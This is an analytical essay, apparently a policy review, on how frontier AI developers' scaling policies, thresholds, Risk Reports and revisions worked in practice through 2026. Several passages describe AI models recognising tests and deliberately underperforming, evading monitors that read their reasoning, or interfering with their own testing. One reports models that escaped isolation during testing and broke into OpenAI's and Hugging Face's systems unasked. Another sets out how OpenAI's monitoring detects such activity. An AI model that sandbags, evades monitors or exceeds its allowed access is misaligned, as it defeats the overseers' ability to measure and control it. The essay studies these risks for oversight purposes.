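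Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had reached the threshold if it scored below certain lines, but by then this model had roughly reached those lines. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613 against a line of 0.6, which the test's designer had chosen by judgement. On another test it sped up computer code 427-fold, against a line of 300-fold meant to represent 40 hours of human work, according to the AI education company SmarterX. Anthropic did not conclude that the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company relied mainly on staff members' impressions of how the model handled long, complicated work and on a survey of 16 employees.

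Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people surveyed thought the model was more likely than not to become a full substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. They said it could not manage a vague week-long task, lacked taste, and had too little knowledge of the organisation to set priorities. Yet their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity, and some thought that powerful enough supporting software could already bring it close to the threshold. SmarterX quotes Anthropic as saying that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

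METR (2026) reviewed the part of the Risk Report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to this survey as a no. It also thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced anyone. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

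Anthropic had already tried to avoid depending on such judgements. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one. Each report would meet the standard for models above the AI R&D-4 threshold, whether or not the model had crossed it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 appeared on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's release. It covers the risk that a model might damage the organisation it works in, for instance by deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. The company has to argue that the model is unlikely to have such goals, that tests would probably have revealed them, and that monitoring limits what it could do.

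This was a sensible way around the threshold, because staff could address the danger without first settling whether the model equalled a junior researcher. It also gave outsiders an argument to examine, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. But the risk of sabotage is no easier to measure than whether a model equals a junior researcher. Anthropic's February Risk Report judged that risk "very low but not negligible", and the company has since raised it to low, according to The Next Web.

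### What it costs to declare a threshold crossed

Doubtful results are more troublesome at some thresholds than at others because, as Karnofsky points out, unattainable requirements push staff towards finding less danger. The people judging a model can be cautious when crossing a threshold means a manageable amount of extra work. But if crossing it would halt the company's main business while competitors continued, they can, without lying, interpret every uncertain result as showing that the model hasn't crossed it. They might give more weight to a reassuring test, ask for another trial, or adopt a demanding interpretation of the threshold.

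Karnofsky was thinking of the next thresholds, for novel biological weapons and for much more extensive automation of research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. Employees generally understood the old policy to require protection against government-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also described pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track.

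Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern, though that does not prove that incentives caused them. When the company was unsure about Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards, which it had already prepared. For the AI R&D-4 threshold, the security standard was already in place, so the only additional requirement was a written argument about sabotage. The company wrote one without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold. Crossing CBRN-4, the threshold for novel biological weapons, would have brought far more demanding requirements. Anthropic said that its case for ruling this out for Opus 4.6 was less clear than it would have liked and that substantial uncertainty remained, but it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

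One innocent explanation is that the evidence against crossing the higher threshold may have been better than it was for the lower one. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it still made errors that produced unworkable protocols. Companies also sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions, as when OpenAI found that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's doubt is honest or just convenient, because the company would publish the same sentence either way.

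Karnofsky's remedy was to weaken the link between the finding and the penalty. He thinks staff can describe risks more honestly in a Risk Report if admitting a high risk doesn't automatically oblige the company to stop. He is probably right, but a finding with no automatic consequence also puts less pressure on the company to change course. As long as a company both measures the risk and bears the consequences of the result, it has to give up some candour or some of the constraint on itself. An independent assessor could ease this conflict, since its staff would lose nothing by reporting that a model had crossed a threshold.

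### When a model recognises a test

All of these decisions depend on a model behaving in tests roughly as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to assume. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

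A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. If dangerous models did deliberately do badly, however, a low score would be much weaker evidence of safety, while a high score would remain almost as strong evidence of danger. In an invented example, a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A dangerous model scores low on a test 5 per cent of the time, and a harmless one does so 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 5 per cent after a low score and 90 per cent after a high one. If dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately do badly in 30 per cent of cases, those chances become 27 per cent and 87 per cent.

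Anthropic relies on low test scores to rule out thresholds, so a model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms could undermine the results Anthropic most needs to trust. The rule for cases of doubt offers no protection if the poor performance looks genuine, because staff would have no reason to doubt it.

The sabotage reports may be even more open to doubt than the capability tests. An examiner can often see how well a model performs a task, but can't easily distinguish a model that behaves well because it recognises a test from one that always behaves well. Anthropic has tried to address this by suppressing the signals inside Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test, then running behavioural audits and a biology benchmark. It also warns that more capable models may be better at subverting evaluation and monitoring.

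Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could have interfered with its own testing. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. That absence of evidence is less reassuring because Anthropic looked for harmful goals partly through the kind of testing that a harmful model might have influenced.

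### Judgement behind the numbers

Defenders of the policies can cite Opus 4 as an example of good judgement under a sensible procedure. Anthropic had decided in advance who would carry the burden of proof. When the tests were inconclusive, it accepted the drawbacks of stronger protection without waiting for anyone to prove that the model was dangerous. A second team criticised the evidence before the executives decided, and the company published enough detail for outsiders to find weaknesses. In their view, a threshold was always meant to mark the point at which a company has to stop, gather evidence and justify going on, rather than to measure exactly how dangerous a model is.

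Critics can use the same record to argue that the technical presentation hid a discretionary choice. The designer of one test chose its 0.6 cutoff by judgement, and Anthropic set aside the experts' average in virology once every model had beaten it. It overrode a reassuring score for Opus 4, accepted middling virology scores for Sonnet 4, and discounted Opus 4.6's success on research tasks. Each decision may have been reasonable, but the company had so much freedom in weighing the tests against each other that a reader could not have predicted its actions from the scores alone. On this view, the public hears that a model "does not cross" a threshold and mistakes executives' decision about how much doubt to tolerate for a measurement.

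The critics are right that the tests did not settle these cases. But "concealed" is too harsh a word for Anthropic's documents from 2025 and 2026, because the company itself reported that its assessments were subjective and its doubts unresolved. The defenders' best evidence comes from a case in which the company could be cautious without stopping work on its best model. The evidence would be more persuasive if a company treated an equally doubtful result as crossing the threshold even if that meant stopping such work.

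In practice, Anthropic's thresholds have come to resemble the 80 per cent rule in American employment law, which triggers a dispute about a hiring test but does not settle it. In an employment case, however, the people affected can argue their side before there is a ruling. Most of the argument over Opus 4.6 took place inside Anthropic, and METR's objections to the staff survey appeared in May 2026, three months after the model went on sale.

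## What the revisions loosened, technical requirements or institutional ones

The company that interprets an unclear test result can also rewrite the policy that sets its consequences. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised theirs. The revisions show which commitments the companies still wanted to keep after some experience of keeping them.

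If the companies see safety mainly as an engineering problem, we would expect them to protect their technical requirements and give up the institutional ones more easily. The table sorts the main changes into these two categories. Technical requirements concern what staff measure and how they protect a model. Institutional requirements concern who decides, what the company must do or disclose beforehand, and when a promise binds it. A few changes could fit either category.

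| Version | Change | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Technical | Loosened |
| | Fixed safety buffer below each threshold dropped | Technical | Loosened |
| | New threshold for automated AI research | Technical | Tightened |
| | Tests no longer fixed in advance with the board's approval | Institutional | Loosened |
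| | Escape clause widened | Institutional | Loosened |
| | Internal critique and outside advice on test reports | Institutional | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold | Technical | Tightened |
| | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Institutional | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Technical | Tightened |
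| | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Institutional | Loosened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked | Technical | Loosened |
| | Safeguards may fall if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Institutional | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Insiders with access to the weights left out of the ASL-3 security standard | Technical | Loosened |
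| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Technical | Tightened |
| | Safety reviews extended to some internal uses | Institutional | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Security against state hackers becomes a recommendation | Technical | Loosened |
| | Promise to pause dropped | Institutional | Loosened |
| | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Institutional | Tightened |
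| | Board and Trust must approve decisions that rest largely on rivals' risks | Institutional | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Institutional | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees entitled to the full Risk Report | Institutional | Loosened |
| | Public must learn of every redaction | Institutional | Tightened |

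The companies weakened both kinds of requirement. Five of the nine technical changes loosened a requirement, as did seven of the thirteen institutional ones, but the changes differ too much in importance for these counts to mean much. The content of the institutional changes is more revealing. Nearly all those that tightened a requirement oblige someone to write, review or disclose an argument, whereas nearly all those that loosened one give the company more freedom to act. The clearest exception is that Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway.

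### Fixed tests give way to judgement

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests it had specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required staff to argue, from whatever evidence they had, that a model was well short of each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers. The first policy had also called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed a test would still have to become much more capable to reach the threshold. Anthropic replaced this buffer with informal forecasts because, it said, nobody could yet calculate one with confidence.

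On the same day as these changes, Anthropic admitted four lapses, three of which involved requirements that the changes relaxed. One round of tests was late, and the company extended the interval between rounds to six months. Staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, and the new text no longer requires that update. They had also neglected a buffer in one set of tests, and the company removed the buffer. The fourth lapse, the omission of some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, led to closer tracking.

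Anthropic had respectable reasons for each change. Staff had found that a three-month cycle made them test often instead of testing well, and a buffer that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But in three cases out of four, the company changed the rule to fit its own conduct, which raises doubt about whether the policy could restrain it.

Version 2.0 also turned one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a checkpoint. Under the first policy, a model with this ability would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic now thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. Reaching the checkpoint would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation.

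In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive together in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change is sensible as engineering, but the old promise also made the company decide what would be too dangerous before it had a model close to that threshold and a financial stake in the answer.

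Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote in the new version excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process model weights. The standard still covered other employees.

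Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. But a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also suggests that Anthropic may have fitted the standard to what it could meet by the release date. However, Karnofsky's account of the earlier confusion among staff supports a more innocent reading, that the company was settling what the standard had always meant.

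The change is also hard to classify as purely technical or purely institutional. It appears in a technical security standard, but it concerns trusted colleagues, and a company protects itself against them partly by vetting staff and dividing authority.

### Persuasion leaves one policy and enters another

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it said it would address the danger in other ways, such as investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning. This appeared to replace a test with an institutional remedy, which critics of technocratic safety might welcome. But it also removed persuasion from the only policy under which a bad test result could delay a release.

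Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. The same revision extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

These two decisions weaken the explanation that persuasion stayed out of the policies because nobody could measure it. Two companies with similar expertise looked at the same immature science in the same year, and one removed persuasion from its list of dangers while the other added it. Measurement was difficult for both, so the difference must have come partly from how much uncertainty each would accept in a threshold or how seriously each took the danger.

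### Promises that depend on rivals

The largest group of loosened institutional requirements concerns competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help prevent it. Under version 2.0, it was enough for a competitor to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

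A reckless developer on the verge of destroying the world would be rare, but competitors with slightly weaker filters are common. The duties attached to the wider clause would not have stopped Anthropic from lowering its own protection.

OpenAI's version, introduced in April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world risk has changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition sets a minimum that Anthropic's clause lacked, but that minimum falls whenever the least careful company lowers its standards.

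Google DeepMind had already written in February 2025 that its use of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Within about six months, the three leading developers had each made their promises more conditional on the others' behaviour. This fits the view that competition was shaping the policies, but it does not show that any developer used the exceptions. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, had not yet arisen.

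### Version 3 and the end of the promise to pause

Version 2.2 opens by calling the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate protection is in place. The detailed rules support this description, since Anthropic promised to pause training comparable models if it could not meet the ASL-3 security standard. Version 3.0 removed this language in February 2026.

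Version 3 also split the policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. The most important safeguard moved to the recommendations was security against theft by state-backed hackers. Version 2.2 had required at least this much protection for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3 recommends that frontier developers in general meet the corresponding standard, RAND Security Level 4. GovAI also notes that Anthropic no longer promises the full written case about misaligned models that it once required when AI could replace a junior researcher, although its Risk Reports may include some of that analysis.

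Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It added sabotage by its own models and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its earlier monitoring of cyberattacks, without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a revision meant to increase transparency should have explained their removal.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The revision changes what the company will do when more dangerous abilities appear, which GovAI describes as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could loosen them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker requirements and adds more if rivals are careful or far behind.

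An appendix to version 3.4 lists those cases. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall safety, delaying development if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development to do so.

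Anthropic says that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether these promises apply. Companies guard information about their unreleased models and security, so this uncertainty will be normal. The old policy required Anthropic to keep its strict safeguards even if it knew nothing about its rivals, whereas under the new one no promise to delay takes effect without that knowledge.

Four small updates followed. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and the company now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its new powers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model now meets it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Version 3.4 took effect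 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI also rewrote its framework in 2026.

### The collective action argument

A collective action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone is left worse off and achieves little. Anthropic says this describes frontier AI. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and influence the industry. A pause by the most careful company could therefore make the world more dangerous.

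The argument depends on how strongly Anthropic affects its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers each add a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 4 per cent. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 3 per cent. The pause would raise the total only if it made each of the others more than a third more dangerous. That threshold is higher if the company that pauses has the most capable models and contributes more than a quarter of the risk.

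Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other companies. Several have adopted similar frameworks and classifiers, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he gets recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says rivals almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done this. He also accepts that staying in the lead accelerates the field, which works against this influence. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect, so the collective action argument shows that a lone pause could backfire, but not that it would.

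GovAI accepts that the problem is real and describes three options for a company that could not meet its own requirements. The company could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures. GovAI prefers the last option because it considers an honest statement of limits better than a commitment nobody will follow.

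GovAI still thinks something was lost. The old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation. An actual pause would have been a believable signal that the danger was serious, and might have helped solve the collective action problem by pushing governments to act. GovAI doubts that a Risk Report in which the company called the danger unacceptable but defended the release would have the same effect.

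The argument also justifies only some of Anthropic's changes, because it applies only to measures that are very expensive or slow a company down. It doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise minimum staffing and spending for its safety goals, or require the board to approve every release above a certain level of ability. GovAI suggests both and considers them relatively cheap. The first would help engineers finish their work, and the second would give more people the power to block a release. Anthropic would benefit from either even if its rivals did neither.

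If companies cannot restrain themselves alone, the obvious remedy is for governments to restrain them all. GovAI thought in March 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to bring this about than its own reasoning called for. Anthropic later published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes that governments be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. But in October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

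Amodei asked for more the following month, including laws to control the overall pace of development. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The draft bill makes it hard to treat the collective action argument as settled company strategy. A company that drops a promise because only the law can solve the problem should at least not promote a law that makes governments less able to do so.

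### What a Risk Report adds

Anthropic presents the Risk Report and the Roadmap as new sources of discipline. A Risk Report must describe the dangers Anthropic considered and why it chose them, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place, and the remaining danger. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Such models can do harm inside the company before any customer sees them. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

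Some of the rules address the temptation to use rivals as an excuse. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to it. If it justifies a decision partly by citing the risk from other companies, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of its continued work, and describe its efforts to warn the public and obtain regulation. In each report, it must also review earlier decisions about internal models and any Roadmap goals it missed.

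Anthropic's August 2026 report devotes nearly 60 pages, before the appendix, to whether the company's models might secretly work against it. The report divides the case into numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then discusses the argument's limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Critics can challenge this kind of report much more easily than a statement that a model scored below a threshold, because they can say which claim fails. But it is also a specialist's document, written by the company whose decision it defends.

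### Sorting the Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable". The company grades itself on them and says they are not hard commitments. It hopes that public deadlines will force departments to cooperate, as the ASL-3 standard did. Anthropic (2026) and its archive of former goals allow a fairly complete count for the first eight months.

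| Goal | Kind | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of extreme security | Technical | Broadly achieved after a delay |
| Red-teaming that outperforms outside attackers | Technical | Achieved early |
| Many smaller security improvements | Technical | Due July 2027 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Technical | Due January 2027 |
| Central records of AI development, monitored by AI | Mostly technical | Due January 2027 |
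| Training and behaviour in line with Claude's Constitution | Mostly technical | Partly met, then retired |
| Report on the retention of customers' data | Institutional | Written, with no new goal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Institutional | Published |
| Proposal on independent evaluators inside companies | Institutional | Due December 2026 |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | Institutional | Due January 2027 |

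The two goals marked "mostly technical" also have an institutional side. One includes watching for misconduct by employees, and the other includes publishing Claude's Constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have.

The technical goals generally require Anthropic to build something or change how it works. The four institutional goals each call for a document, and three of them concern what governments should do. None transfers a decision from Anthropic's executives to anyone else. If the Roadmap were the company's whole safety programme, the charge of technocracy would be almost entirely right. Anthropic's institutional changes are elsewhere, in the Trust's new powers and the company's work with outside evaluators.

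The red-teaming goal shows the format at its best. Anthropic wanted an internal method for defeating its biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports a test on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic finished nearly three months early, and the figures are specific enough for someone else to dispute.

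Other goals were softer. Ten days before one of its security prototypes was due, Anthropic moved the deadline from May to September to spend more effort on ordinary security. It then declared the goal broadly achieved, although it had done little of the planned work on physical security. The study of data retention was supposed to lead to either new Roadmap goals or an announcement that there would be none. Anthropic announced that there would be none and said other internal processes would supply enough pressure.

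Anthropic had promised, as part of its Constitution goal, to check training data regularly. It stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended.

Anthropic keeps the old wording and dates online, which provides useful but limited accountability. Anyone can see that a goal has changed, but they have to take the company's word for whether the reason was a better plan or a lack of staff.

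Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and its industry recommendations call for roughly RAND Level 4 security at that point. Yet its broad programme of security improvements has a target of July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the items. By its own estimates, then, the danger may arrive before Anthropic has finished preparing for it, and version 3 no longer obliges the company to wait if that happens.

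### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people who had relied on the old policy felt cheated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. This is a stronger complaint than that the policy became weaker, because people who joined Anthropic or defended it in public, believing it would stop if necessary, cannot get those years back.

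Anthropic's defence is that the policy was never unconditional, because the company could always amend it and a footnote contained an escape clause. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the text had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it had still "been easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself.

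The text partly supports both sides. A careful reader of version 2 could find the broad exception in a footnote. But the opening summary of version 2.2 calls the policy a public commitment, and the rules on pausing state what the company "will" do, so the company should expect readers to remember the promise.

It is harder to establish whether staff misled people in conversation. The LessWrong commenter reported more than a dozen such assurances, but an anonymous recollection cannot show how widespread they were or whether the employees believed them. GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. This seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied. It still makes Anthropic responsible for the misunderstanding, because the company benefited from it in recruitment and reputation.

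The argument was still going in October 2026, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among nine criticisms of Anthropic. He added that the company had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the internal use of models. GovAI describes this document as the one Anthropic uses to meet its legal duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Amodei, who defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. Those decisions are relevant to whether Anthropic cares about safety, but not to whether it withdrew a promise.

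Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes and wrote that a company of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost daily, but he stood by its overall record. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although its policy no longer required this.

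### Which changes fit which view

The risk-management critics warned in 2023 that escape clauses would suit any company that thought itself more responsible than its rivals. The revisions support that warning, since all three leading developers made their promises depend on what rivals do. Loose wording also proved easy to loosen further. But the critics' main complaint was that the policies skipped the assessment of remaining risk, and Risk Reports now attempt that assessment. Anthropic introduced them in the same revision that dropped the pause, which counts against the expectation that rigorous assessment produces restraint.

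Defenders had expected companies to try out rules, find their faults and improve them. Much of the record fits that expectation, including the abandoned buffer, the reporting channels and the Trust's new powers. Defenders can also fairly say that Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections when it could have cut them. The dropped pause fits their view badly, because the conditional pause was central to the original idea, Karnofsky had hoped it would become an industry standard, and Anthropic removed it just as its models approached the abilities for which it had written the strictest rules. The incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed explains why Anthropic wanted a change, but it could have kept the obligation and let someone else make the declaration.

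The revisions weaken the sociotechnical critics' complaint that scaling policies reduce safety to test scores, but strengthen their complaint about technocracy. Anthropic made tests less central, replacing fixed tests first with reasoned cases and then with long reports about models, people and competitors. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation, a social harm that is hard to measure. But fixed tests had limited what Anthropic's experts could decide, and each step away from them left more to those experts' judgement.

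The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest example. Anthropic's duty to commission an outside review and its promises to delay for safety both depend on it. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the overall progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. For instance, if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, the threshold would require an 81-fold gain.

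The July revision added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was doing much of the work but overall progress stayed level because other sources of improvement had slowed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its reasons for each clarification are technical and plausible. But a footnote about how to count progress now helps determine when Anthropic has to show the full evidence to anyone outside the company.

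## Whether the policies have held back training or release

If scaling policies govern the companies that wrote them, they should sometimes hold back training or a release. Anthropic's switch to ASL-3 in 2025 is weak evidence of this, because the company put stronger safeguards on a model that it released anyway. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice halted parts of its training, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. These delays count in favour of the policies only if the policies caused them. A company without a scaling policy might also halt or postpone training because something had gone wrong or because its executives thought it wise.

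### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's first halt followed an accident that became public in July 2026. Its testers had reduced the safeguards on unreleased models to see the full extent of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

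OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large training runs and its own staff's use of its best models. The company later concluded that the safeguards already on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in, but nobody had applied them to this test. Uber's managers had similarly neglected an existing check.

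The accident exposed a weakness in if-then commitments. Staff choose safeguards according to how capable they think a model is, so if they underestimate it, the safeguards will be too weak. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development only when a model reaches Critical, the highest level. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical, so this rule did not cover the one that escaped. The testing also added to the danger, because a policy based on dangerous abilities needs someone to draw those abilities out, often with safeguards removed, and that is safe only if the model cannot escape.

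OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for doing well at tasks. The accident caused these first halts, and no capability threshold was involved.

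### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, the upcoming Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

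OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

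OpenAI treated a doubtful test result as crossing a threshold, even though that meant interrupting at least part of the work on its best model. This is the best evidence so far that a threshold can hold a company back. Anthropic's handling of its own doubtful results had left open whether any company would do this.

The interruption was only partial, because some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements and continued. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of tasks were still paused, and that safety research would be among the first to move to the more secure systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments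 four days later.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

It is hard to tell how much of that time was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems after the break-in and gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. But the finding about Astra did lead to some of the restrictions. From 7 August the company monitored every use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and testing. It also put Astra under its strictest security and limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Most likely, the accident started the slowdown, and the threshold then extended it and made it stricter for Astra.

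### What OpenAI required before release

The new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research staff, who are rightly expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

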